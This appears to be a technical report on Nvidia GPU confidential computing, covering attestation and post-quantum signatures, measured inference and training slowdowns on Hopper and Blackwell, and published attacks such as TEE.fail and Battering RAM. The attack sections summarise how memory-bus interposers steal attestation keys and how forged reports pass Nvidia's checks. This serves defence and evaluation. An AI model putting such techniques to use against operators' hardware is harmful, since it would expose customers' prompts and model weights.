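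More devices can now produce their own attestation reports. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch and several network cards. Nvidia publishes reference values for its networking products in a standard format so others can write their own verifiers. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nertney and Gilson describe the task of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. Nvidia is also extending attestation to monitor whole fleets.

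### Signature algorithms

Nvidia's attestation software uses ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Nvidia's programming reference includes a function for producing result tokens with ES384, which combines ECDSA on the P-384 curve with the SHA-384 hash. NVIDIA (2025) lists the same curve and hash for reports from its network devices. The GPUs almost certainly sign their reports the same way, although these documents don't state it.

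An ECDSA private key is a secret number *d*, and the public key is a point on the curve:

*Q = dG*

Here *G* is a fixed public point. Anyone who can compute *d* from *Q* can forge signatures, and a large enough quantum computer could compute it. An attacker with Nvidia's root key could create certificates for GPUs that don't exist, and those certificates would pass every check.

Signatures forged with a quantum computer threaten only attestations that take place after such a computer exists. The Diffie-Hellman exchange that sets up the session keys is at risk sooner, because an attacker can record the encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. If that traffic includes model weights, the delay might not matter to the attacker.

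The US standards agency NIST plans to disallow ECDSA and elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman by 2035, according to a timetable in Doroz's *Accelerated Quantum Supercomputing and PQC*. *Updates On SPDM Specifications* (Hilland and Henning, 2025) lists support for post-quantum replacements, including ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key agreement, among SPDM's goals.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a plan or date for moving GPU attestation to these algorithms. The tokens would be fairly easy to change because software generates them. The GPUs are harder to change because a firmware update can't replace a fused identity key. Firmware might be able to derive a post-quantum key from the fused secret, but Nvidia would then need a safe way to certify that key for GPUs already in data centers.

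## How much slower inference and training become, compared with Hopper

Attestation adds only a short delay at startup, while the lasting slowdown comes from the encrypted links. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attesting a CVM and one H200 took about 1.2 seconds when the verifier was on the same machine.

Studies measure this slowdown in different ways, so the same result can look larger or smaller. If a server produces 100 tokens per second normally and 80 in confidential mode, it has lost 20% of its throughput. But each token takes 25% longer, and the unprotected server is 25% faster. When the time per token rises by a fraction *x*, the share of throughput lost is:

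*L = x / (1 + x)*

A latency increase of 118% therefore means that the server has lost 54% of its throughput.

### The cost of one decode step

The simplest model of the slowdown multiplies the number of kernel launches in a decode step, *N*, by the extra time each launch takes in confidential mode, *c*. If a step normally takes time *T*, then:

*ΔT = N × c*

*L = ΔT / (T + ΔT)*

Asad and Grunseid applied this model to Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on one B200. They used vLLM, a popular open-source inference program, and handled eight requests at a time. The server produced 1,772 tokens per second with confidential mode off and 1,179 with it on, so each step took 4.51 ms and 6.79 ms respectively. They explain the difference with 185 launches that each take about 12.3 µs longer:

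*185 × 12.3 µs ≈ 2.28 ms*

*2.28 / (4.51 + 2.28) ≈ 34%*

The server loses a third of its throughput even though vLLM uses CUDA graphs. vLLM records each step in pieces, split at every attention layer, so the CPU still sends many commands per step.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the successful prediction Asad and Grunseid describe, because they got the 185 by dividing the measured 2.28 ms by about 12 µs. They say the result matches the number of pieces in vLLM's recording, but don't report a separate count. Their synthetic decode step, run without graphs, took about 20 µs longer per launch. At that rate, 2.28 ms would correspond to only 111 launches.

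The model also implies that larger batches reduce the loss, because *ΔT* stays the same while *T* grows. Asad and Grunseid expected vLLM's added time to shrink to about 15% of a step at the batch sizes companies use. *The Serialized Bridge* reports a test of vLLM on a B300 with 128 requests at once, in which the time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 ms and throughput fell by 26%. The added 8.7 ms is almost four times what the smaller test found, so the added time isn't constant, although the two tests used different models and GPUs.

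*The Serialized Bridge* attributes the slowdown to small copies rather than launches. Profiling showed that six copies from CPU to GPU in each step took an average of 1.39 ms each, up from 0.03 ms. Together they account for about 8 ms per step, nearly the whole slowdown. But combining some of the copies saved only 1 ms, and reusing their memory saved nothing. The change that worked was turning off asynchronous scheduling, in which vLLM prepares the next step while the GPU finishes the current one. This suggests that the copies spent most of that time waiting for other work, much like the blocked read-back of a token.

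A better model therefore includes a term *W* for the time that the CPU or GPU spends waiting only because confidential mode is on:

*ΔT ≈ N × c + W*

*W* is probably the larger term for programs that use graphs, because moving SGLang's read-back to a separate thread removed the entire slowdown on one GPU.

Kernel launches add more overhead without CUDA graphs. When Asad and Grunseid turned graphs off in the vLLM test, the loss rose from 33% to 48%, and the confidential server produced 127 tokens per second. Verma and Drean found that turning graphs off added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead. The added overhead is a problem for some interpretability tools, which read a model's internal values while it runs and can't use graphs.

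A model spread over several GPUs has a second cost. If the GPUs make *M* exchanges per step, each delayed by *d*, and send a total of *V* bytes over a link whose bandwidth falls from *b* to *b′*, confidential mode adds up to:

*M × d + V × (1/b′ − 1/b)*

The first term matters most in decode and the second in prefill. Any part of this time that overlaps with computation costs nothing.

### Inference on Blackwell

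Every company that has published Blackwell measurements would benefit commercially from reporting a small slowdown. Nvidia sells the GPUs, and Confidential.ai, Tinfoil and Phala, whose staff wrote *The Serialized Bridge*, sell services that use confidential mode. The large slowdowns that the three smaller companies published are therefore fairly credible.

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5 397B on B300s with a patched version of SGLang and answers of 1,024 tokens. The throughput losses were:

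| Requests at once | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss is 3.9%, about twice the 2% implied by Nvidia's headline figure of "98% of performance". Nvidia says it also measured time to first token, where a delay during prefill would show up most clearly, but it gives no results for it. It also doesn't state how many GPUs shared the model, which affects how much data crossed NVLink.

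The comparison left out SGLang's symmetric memory option, which gives every GPU a communication buffer with the same layout so that the GPUs can use each other's buffers directly. An unprotected server can also combine this option with multicast, so leaving it out probably makes Nvidia's result look somewhat better. The option is off by default, so Nvidia's figures are a fair guide for operators who keep that setting, but they may understate the slowdown for those who have carefully tuned an unprotected server.

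On a single B200, the results of Asad and Grunseid depended almost entirely on the software:

| Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, unmodified SGLang | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, 1 to 32 requests at once | Less than 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, ten combinations of prompt and answer length | 1.2% in the median case, 6.5% at worst |

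The first and third rows exaggerate the benefit of the patches, because a 72-billion-weight model takes longer per step and would lose a smaller share of its speed anyway. Nemotron did well without patches because its design forces SGLang to finish one step before preparing the next, so it had no overlap to lose. A low overhead can therefore mean that the unprotected program was already missing an optimization.

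Confidential mode can increase the GPU energy used per token even when it lowers power draw. With 64 requests at once, the unpatched server's GPU drew 543 watts instead of 687, but throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, so each token took about 29% more GPU energy. In the Nemotron test, energy per token hardly changed. Asad and Grunseid also conclude that confidential mode doesn't increase energy use, since the GPU draws less power when it is waiting, but they don't account for the extra time each token takes.

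Their main test with several GPUs used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion weights at a time. With patched software, eight B200s, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, the model lost 2.8% of its speed in one set of five runs and 3.6% in another.

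Verma and Drean compared inference programs on B300s. With adapted software such as TensorRT-LLM, the time per token rose by as little as 1%. With unadapted vLLM running the large open model Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs, it rose by 49% to 118%. The two studies are broadly consistent. Adapted software usually loses a few percent of its speed, while unadapted software often loses a third or more.

*The Serialized Bridge* reports losses of 13% to 28% for four models running in vLLM on one B300. It also lists a 1.1% loss for GPT-OSS-120B, but in that test the server received only 1.19 requests per second. A server with spare capacity can keep up with that load even if its maximum throughput has fallen a lot.

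### Batch size and the length of prompts and answers

With unpatched software, confidential computing slows inference less when batches are larger. In Verma and Drean's Kimi tests, the 118% increase in time per token was for one request with a short prompt, and the 49% increase was for 32 requests with long prompts. The GPU had more work in each step, so the fixed delays took up a smaller share of the time. Longer prompts also helped when the batch size stayed the same. With the open model Gemma 4 31B on one B300 and eight requests at once, the loss fell from 22% for 128-token prompts and answers to 11% for 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers.

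With patched software, however, the slowdown grows with the number of simultaneous requests. MiniMax-M2.7 had no measurable slowdown with one or eight requests, but slowed by 5.4% with 64 or 128. In NVIDIA's results, the slowdown for short prompts also grew with the number of requests, up to 128. The patches remove most of the fixed delays but leave the overhead of traffic between GPUs, which grows with batch size.

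The single-request result also gives a rough indication of the delay in each NVLink exchange. MiniMax-M2.7 produced 172.7 tokens per second with confidential mode off, or one every 5.8 ms. If each step included 120 all-reduces and each took 10 µs longer, the server would have lost about 17% of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid measured no loss, though only in a single run. The extra delay per exchange measured in small tests may therefore largely disappear when a program uses graphs and a suitable all-reduce.

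Short answers were the worst case for patched software. Asad and Grunseid varied only the length of the answer, with 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests at once. The last column follows from their throughput figures:

| Answer length | Tokens per second, mode off | Tokens per second, mode on | Loss | Extra time per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
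| 512 tokens | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.28 s |

The repeated runs for 2,048-token answers give 0.73 and 0.95 seconds, so the 1.1% in the last row is probably unusually low. Confidential mode seems to add about 0.8 seconds for every 32 requests, however long the answers are. This is good evidence that most of the slowdown comes from prefill, as Asad and Grunseid argue.

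They attribute the cost to encrypting the all-reduces, but their bandwidth figures don't support this. If the model performs 120 all-reduces and each token takes up 16 KB in every one, the 32 prompts would produce about 64 GB of traffic. At the all-reduce speeds they measured on four GPUs, confidential mode would add less than 0.1 seconds. Slower launches during prefill and the loss of multicast may explain some of the rest.

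### Parallelism and speculative decoding

Using fewer GPUs for each copy of a model usually reduces the throughput lost to confidential computing. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 in vLLM with tensor parallelism across four and eight B300s. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 41% on four GPUs and 54% on eight. With 128 requests, it fell by 27% and 32%. They recommend running two four-GPU copies of a model instead of one eight-GPU copy when response time matters.

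Asad and Grunseid found the same pattern with MiniMax-M2.7, which lost 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The four-GPU server produced 94% as many tokens as the eight-GPU one, so the extra four GPUs would have helped little for this model even without confidential mode.

Another option is expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different GPUs instead of splitting every layer. Asad and Grunseid recommend combining it with separate copies of the attention blocks, so that those blocks need no all-reduce. Their evidence comes from two patched servers with 256-token answers:

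| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across two GPUs | Qwen3.5 397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The trends fit their explanation, but the two servers ran different models on different numbers of GPUs, so parallelism may not be the only cause. MiniMax-M2.7 also showed no loss with 32,000-token prompts in another test, which split the model across eight GPUs but produced much longer answers. The advice is reasonable, though a customer should test it on their own model.

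Speculative decoding can greatly increase the overhead of confidential mode. A fast method predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, which reduces the number of steps if most predictions are right. But predicting and checking require more communication between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from between 21% and 26% to about 70%. *The Serialized Bridge* reports its worst result for a small GLM model in a setup that relied heavily on speculative decoding, where the unprotected server was 2.42 times as fast. Speculative decoding is most useful when a server has few requests, which is also when confidential mode slows unpatched software the most.

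Confidential mode can also slow servers that store old conversations' KV caches in CPU memory and copy them back when the user returns. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that in one such test on a B300, confidential mode increased the time to the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Turning off asynchronous scheduling reduced it to 413 ms, because the large KV cache copies no longer competed with the small copies in every decode step.

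### Training

Training has longer steps than decode. Each step processes a batch of examples, works backwards to compute how each weight should change, and updates the weights. A step with seconds of arithmetic should hide many fixed delays, but the GPUs also exchange much more data.

| Training job | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-weight model, bf16 (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 12% |
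| Same model, FP8 (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 19% |
| 43-billion-weight mixture of experts (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights (Verma and Drean) | 8 B300s | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA (Verma and Drean) | 8 B300s | 30% |

The formats bf16 and FP8 store numbers in 16 and 8 bits. Asad and Grunseid give the bf16 loss as 13% because they compare step times, which rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. They say FP8 loses more because its faster arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But with confidential mode off, their FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 13.95 seconds for bf16. FP8 training needs extra operations to keep its numbers in range, and slower launches of those operations in confidential mode could be a better explanation.

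The two studies also explain the slowdown differently. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs, while Verma and Drean emphasize launches, transfers between CPU and GPU, and coordination. Verma and Drean's LoRA results support their explanation. LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, so the GPUs have less to compute and fewer changes to exchange. If the volume of encrypted data were the main problem, LoRA should lose less performance than full training, but it lost more. It also lost 32% on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink.

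Differences in software probably explain much of the gap between the slowdowns of 10% to 12% and those of 21% to 30%. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron-core, Nvidia's library for training large models, with steps of 14 to 18 seconds for the large dense model. Verma and Drean used ready-made fine-tuning recipes from Nvidia's NeMo AutoModel, which may launch more small kernels for the same amount of arithmetic. The B300 is also a faster chip, and the models differed. Nobody has run the same training job with both programs, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

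### Where the 41-fold slowdown comes from

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger slowdown for training. They studied data parallelism, in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then use all-reduces to combine their gradients, the numbers used to update the model's weights. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average as without a TEE, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case.

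Lee and colleagues didn't measure this on Nvidia's multi-GPU confidential mode, because the necessary drivers weren't available to them. They wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt and authenticate the traffic. In their design, *k* all-reduces among *n* GPUs require this many rounds of cryptography:

*4 × k × (n − 1)*

GPT-2 XL, an older language model, slowed down the most. It needed 142 all-reduces per step and therefore 1,704 rounds. Each GPU also processed only one example at a time, so it did little computation relative to the encryption.

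The researchers checked their programs against a real H100 in confidential mode, and the results for language models differed by only 1.3% on average. But they used a single GPU, so they couldn't check whether they had imitated the traffic between GPUs correctly. Neither generation handles that traffic the way they assumed. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated hardware that reduces bandwidth only modestly.

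Even in the emulation, changing the software to send the gradients in bigger groups reduced the worst slowdown from 41.6-fold to about threefold. Another method, which divides the weights among the GPUs, took only 21% longer with two GPUs.

The 41.6-fold figure has nevertheless spread as a hardware result. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* compares it with the 7% overhead of inference on Hopper and says that "both numbers are real". It then tries to reproduce the slowdown by assuming encrypted gradients move at 4 GB/s, Nvidia's figure for encryption on the CPU. But Asad and Grunseid measured 156 GB/s for an all-reduce in confidential mode on the B200. The emulation is best read as a warning about encrypting GPU traffic in software.

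### What Hopper loses

Early studies found that Hopper's confidential mode slowed inference only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested single H100 and H200 GPUs with one request at a time. Llama 3.1 8B ran 6.9% slower on the H100 and 8.8% slower on the H200. A 14-billion-parameter model ran 4.6% and 6.2% slower, and Llama 3.1 70B ran no slower on the H100 and 2.3% slower on the H200. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar slowdowns of 4% to 8% on the H100.

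The 70B result is of limited use because the model was so slow even with confidential mode off. Zhu and colleagues compressed it to fit on one H100, where it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 ms. Confidential mode added only about 0.6 ms per token to the 8B model, and a delay that small would not be noticeable in 400 ms. However, Verma and Drean also found that larger models lose less speed. On a single H200, the loss was 8% for an 8B Llama model and 1% for a 70B one.

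Later studies found larger losses. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the throughput with confidential mode on, rather than off. In both tests, requests seem to have arrived much faster than the server could answer them, so the reported increases in waiting time mostly reflect long queues.

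A second set of tests kept a fixed number of requests in progress. In confidential mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. The unprotected server's throughput kept rising until there were 40 in progress, reaching 1.01 requests per second. Wang and colleagues therefore warn operators against planning capacity from tests with few requests in progress.

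Schambach and colleagues found the largest losses for ordinary inference on Hopper. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 and report differences of 35.0% to 62.8% in tokens per second, but don't state clearly whether they divided by the speed with confidential computing on or off. The time per token rose by 35.2% to 73.9%, which fits much better if they divided by the speed with it on. In that case, throughput fell by 26% to 39%, with smaller losses at larger batch sizes.

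This is several times the loss that Zhu and colleagues measured for the same model on the same type of GPU. Schambach and colleagues stored the weights in FP8 and used TensorRT-LLM, which probably shortened each step and so made the fixed delays a larger share of the total time. Their version of TensorRT-LLM was also much older than the adapted one that Verma and Drean tested. The low losses in early Hopper tests may therefore be partly due to slower software.

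Confidential computing on Hopper also slows workloads that keep loading new models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) reports that a server switching between models had 45% to 70% higher throughput with confidential computing off. Turning it on therefore cut throughput by 31% to 41%, mainly because every switch sends a full set of weights through the encrypted link.

### Why Blackwell loses more

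The fairest comparisons between the generations come from teams that tested both with similar software. Phala and Tinfoil, which both host confidential GPUs, produced all the figures in this table:

| Workload | H200 loss | B300 loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, one GPU, vLLM's default scheduling | 11% | 21% | *The Serialized Bridge* |
| Same, with synchronous scheduling in both modes | 1% | 1% | *The Serialized Bridge* |
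| Same, with synchronous scheduling only in confidential mode | 10% | 9% | *The Serialized Bridge* |
| vLLM under heavy load | About 14% | About 25–30% | Verma and Drean |
| Training all weights, eight GPUs | 18% (Gemma 4 31B) | 21% (Llama 3.3 70B) | Verma and Drean |
| LoRA training, eight GPUs | 32% (Gemma 4 31B) | 30% (Llama 3.3 70B) | Verma and Drean |

The first three rows use the same model, although the vLLM versions may have differed. The training rows use different models, so the small differences between them don't show which generation is better.

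The first row seems to contradict Nvidia's claim that Blackwell delivers "nearly identical throughput" in confidential mode. *The Serialized Bridge* attributes the larger loss to Blackwell's greater speed. If confidential mode adds the same delay per step on both GPUs, the faster one loses a larger share of its throughput. This explains only part of the difference, because the throughput figures imply that the delay was also longer on the B300, at about 7.8 ms per step compared with about 4.6 ms on the H200. With the H200's delay, the B300 would have lost about 14%, not 21%.

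Verma and Drean give two reasons for Blackwell's larger overhead. Confidential mode slows kernel launches more on Blackwell than on Hopper, particularly when a CVM has several GPUs. It also turns off multicast on Blackwell, while Hopper can still use it. Only the slower launches could affect the first row of the table, since that test used one GPU.

The second and third rows suggest that most of the difference on one GPU comes from scheduling. Synchronous scheduling makes vLLM finish each step before it prepares the next. When both the confidential and the unprotected server use it, confidential mode barely slows inference on either generation. But synchronous scheduling also slows an unprotected server, so the third row is a fairer comparison for a customer who would otherwise use the default. In that row, confidential mode slows Blackwell slightly less than Hopper.

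A separate thread for the read-back can recover some of the remaining overlap. On a B300 with 512 requests at once, it raised vLLM's confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 for the unprotected server. The abstract of *The Serialized Bridge* describes this as recovering "up to 92%" of the gap, but by these figures it recovered half. The 92% is the confidential server's throughput as a share of the unprotected server's.

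Customers can therefore remove much of the loss by choosing an adapted inference program, using CUDA graphs and avoiding speculative decoding where it doesn't help. Customers can't change the launch time, but Verma and Drean expect Nvidia can reduce it. They consider the loss of multicast more permanent, although developers can rewrite programs to depend on it less.

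## Attacks on the protection, and what they require

The most serious known attack on Nvidia's confidential mode, TEE.fail, steals the key that an Intel server uses to prove its identity, without touching the GPU. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed it in October 2025. With the stolen key, they ran GPU workloads outside any TEE and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

### TEE.fail

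TDX encrypts the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory bus can recognize a repeated value without decrypting it. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe fitting an interposer to one of a server's DDR5 memory modules and using it to record ciphertext while Intel's attestation software signed a report. One signature gave them enough information to recover the signing key.

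The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a malicious operator has both. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

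The stolen key is the Provisioning Certification Key, on which all of the CPU's SGX and TDX attestation depends. The researchers took it from a machine with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", so security updates didn't prevent the theft. Whoever has the key can use any computer to sign a report for any CVM, including one that doesn't exist. The forum post describes a forged TDX report that verified as "UpToDate" even though its measurements were nonsense.

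Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors, which have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding that stops a malicious hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. The feature doesn't stop an interposer, and the researchers extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library running inside a CVM. Because these keys came from a program rather than the processor, the attack on AMD showed a loss of secrecy, not a forged attestation.

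### Passing Nvidia's attestation with another computer's GPU

The researchers then attacked dstack, software from Phala for running applications in TDX machines. They combined a forged CPU report with a GPU report from a different computer. The GPU report was genuine, so they didn't need to steal any of Nvidia's keys.

This worked because customers rely on the CPU's report to link a GPU to a particular CVM, and the researchers could forge that report. They passed Nvidia's attestation with two applications, a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, while both ran without any protection. An operator who did the same could read every prompt and all the model weights that a customer sent.

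Chuang and colleagues don't name the GPU model in their poster. It was probably a Hopper chip, because CyberInsider reports that they notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August 2025, and Nvidia declared confidential mode on the B200 ready for general use only in August. No public demonstration of the attack appears to have used a Blackwell GPU.

Blackwell nevertheless offers no obvious defense. Its GPU reports have the same gap as Hopper's, and the CPUs are vulnerable too. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company's response to the attack, lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6, which Asad and Grunseid's B200 server used.

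### WireTap and Battering RAM

A few weeks earlier, two other teams had published interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, which some of the TEE.fail researchers also worked on, reads memory traffic in much the same way. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the traffic instead. According to The Hacker News (2025), its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay old copies.

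| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | Up to about $1,000 | Less than €50 | Less than $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Reads traffic | Redirects it | Reads traffic |
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The costs for the first two come from Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, and from KU Leuven.

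Neither DDR4 interposer would work in a current Blackwell server with DDR5 memory. But TDX doesn't detect when someone with physical access replaces the contents of memory with an old copy, as Cheng and colleagues noted in 2023. A DDR5 version of Battering RAM might therefore work against TDX, though building one would be harder because DDR5 is faster.

### Whether "out of scope" is a good answer

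Intel replied that TEE.fail "does not change" its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it didn't plan to provide mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

According to CyberInsider, Nvidia acknowledged the findings, but it doesn't appear to have published its own advisory. Its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, yet two months before the disclosure, its white paper listed attacks using interposers on the CPU's memory bus, the kind of device TEE.fail uses, among those Nvidia wanted to stop.

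The vendors' answer is fairly reasonable for a server rented from a large cloud provider. The provider controls who enters the building, and an employee who fitted an interposer would risk being caught. Confidential computing still protects the customer from someone who breaks into the host's software but has no physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the cloud products as collaborations between hardware makers and cloud operators for this reason. The customer has to trust the operator's physical security, so the guarantee is weaker than one that requires no trust in the operator.

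Securing one data center isn't enough, though, because a stolen key works on any computer. A criminal could buy a used Xeon server, extract its key at home and later break into a cloud provider's host software. The criminal could then present a fake CVM to the provider's customers without visiting the data center. A customer who accepts a report from any genuine Intel CPU wouldn't notice. Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

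Excluding physical attacks is a much weaker answer when the machine's owner is the suspect, because it leaves out attacks by the person the customer or inspector is worried about. The owner can open the server in private and take as long as necessary, and $1,000 is very little compared with the price of eight Blackwell GPUs.

Some blockchain networks already have this problem because they let anyone with a valid attestation join. Secret Network, one of the systems Chuang and colleagues attacked, stores the same master key in an SGX enclave on each of its validators, the computers that run the network. The researchers extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They didn't need a forged attestation, so a fix that protected only Intel's attestation key wouldn't have stopped them.

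### Would TEE-I/O or tighter binding have stopped TEE.fail?

TEE-I/O alone would not have stopped this attack. It changes how the GPU reaches the CVM's memory, but the CPU encrypts that memory in the same way, so an attacker using an interposer would still see repeated ciphertext. The TDX Module, rather than the driver, would check the GPU, but the CPU's report is a remote customer's only evidence that a genuine TDX Module did so. An attacker with the CPU's key can forge that report without running the TDX Module.

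Nvidia could instead add the CPU's identity to the report that the GPU signs. The researchers then couldn't have used a GPU report from an unrelated computer, because it would have named the wrong CPU. But an attacker with a real GPU in confidential mode could connect it to an ordinary program that pretends to be a CVM. If the GPU requested proof of the CPU's identity, the program could send a forged report. The program would receive the customer's data as plaintext before it reached the GPU.

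Tighter binding would therefore make the attack more expensive, because the attacker would need a genuine GPU for every one they claimed to have, but it wouldn't protect the data. Tighter binding would be more useful against an attacker who can substitute GPU reports but can't forge a CPU report. The combined token from Intel Trust Authority, which covers the H100 and B200, doesn't help in either case, because the service can't detect that someone signed the CPU report with a stolen key.

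A real solution would make the ciphertext change whenever the CPU writes to memory. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did this, but Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this approach when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. They also report that a microcode update, which patches the processor's internal instructions, can't change the encryption in existing CPUs. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) adds that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for a hardware fix isn't realistic.

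### Checking who has the machine

Several groups have therefore proposed checking who has physical control of the CPU. CPU makers assume that the server is in a guarded building, but their attestation provides no evidence of this. Flashbots, whose BuilderNet the TEE.fail researchers also broke, calls this problem the "physical-access gap".

The simplest remedy is a list of approved CPUs. The customer accepts reports only from processors known to be in secure locations, so a key from a used server is useless to an attacker. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checking that a machine belongs to a known cloud. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization endorse the TEEs it is responsible for, using a method that works across manufacturers.

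Cloud providers have already built some of this. Google, for example, signs certificates for the virtual security chips in its cloud machines. Rezabek (2026), who describes a system called Proof of Cloud, considers this sufficient when the customer has a contract with the provider. But each provider does it differently, and the method doesn't cover bare-metal servers, which customers rent without the provider's virtualization software. It also fails when the parties don't trust each other or don't know each other's identities.

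All these methods add a person or organization that the customer has to trust. They also depend on the CPU's history, because an inspection of the approved building might not reveal that someone extracted the key before the CPU arrived there. This is less of a concern for an operator who buys new processors directly from Intel or AMD than for one who buys used machines.

### Attacks that need only software

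Some attacks on the CPU need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. The researchers took control of the security processor and extracted its secret seed. The processor derives the keys that sign SEV-SNP reports from this seed and the firmware version, so an attacker with the seed could sign a report that lists newer firmware than the machine has. This breaks attestation on Milan about as badly as TEE.fail breaks it on Intel, but the researchers didn't demonstrate the attack on AMD's newer generations.

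Gascon, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) found a way for a malicious host to recover the prompts users send to a language model inside a TDX CVM. In their attack, TDXRay, the host observes which parts of memory the CVM uses while it splits a prompt into tokens, and infers the text from the pattern without decrypting anything. A confidential GPU doesn't prevent this if the CPU does the splitting, as it usually does, because the prompt leaks before it reaches the GPU. Intel excludes this kind of side channel from its threat model too, even though TDX is supposed to protect against a malicious host.

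These attacks exploit particular processors, not the mathematics of encryption and signatures. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. The effect on attestation is unknown until the companies name the algorithms.

### Leaks around the encrypted data

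Gu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in Nvidia's own part of the system. They tested an H100 attached to an AMD CVM, using two versions of the driver, and identified six paths by which the CPU and GPU exchange data. The host can read the bounce buffers on these paths, so the researchers checked what it could learn from them:

| Path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP, which manages the GPU | Encrypted contents, but most of the queue information in plaintext |
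| Memory transfers through the GSP | The time taken can reveal the size of larger transfers |
| Reports of GPU memory errors | A plaintext pointer to a position in the error buffer |
| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Plaintext queue entries, positions and completion signals |
| Commands to erase memory | Plaintext completion signals |
| Ordinary CUDA work | Unknown, because the software is closed |

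The first finding is the most worrying because it may affect integrity as well as secrecy. The host can't read or forge commands, but it can change the plaintext pointers that mark the next command in the queue. Gu and colleagues say this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, which might "partially undermine execution integrity". They recommend that Nvidia encrypt the queue information too.

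The timing leak is smaller. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer. An observer could learn something about how much data the driver moves through the GSP, but not what the data contains.

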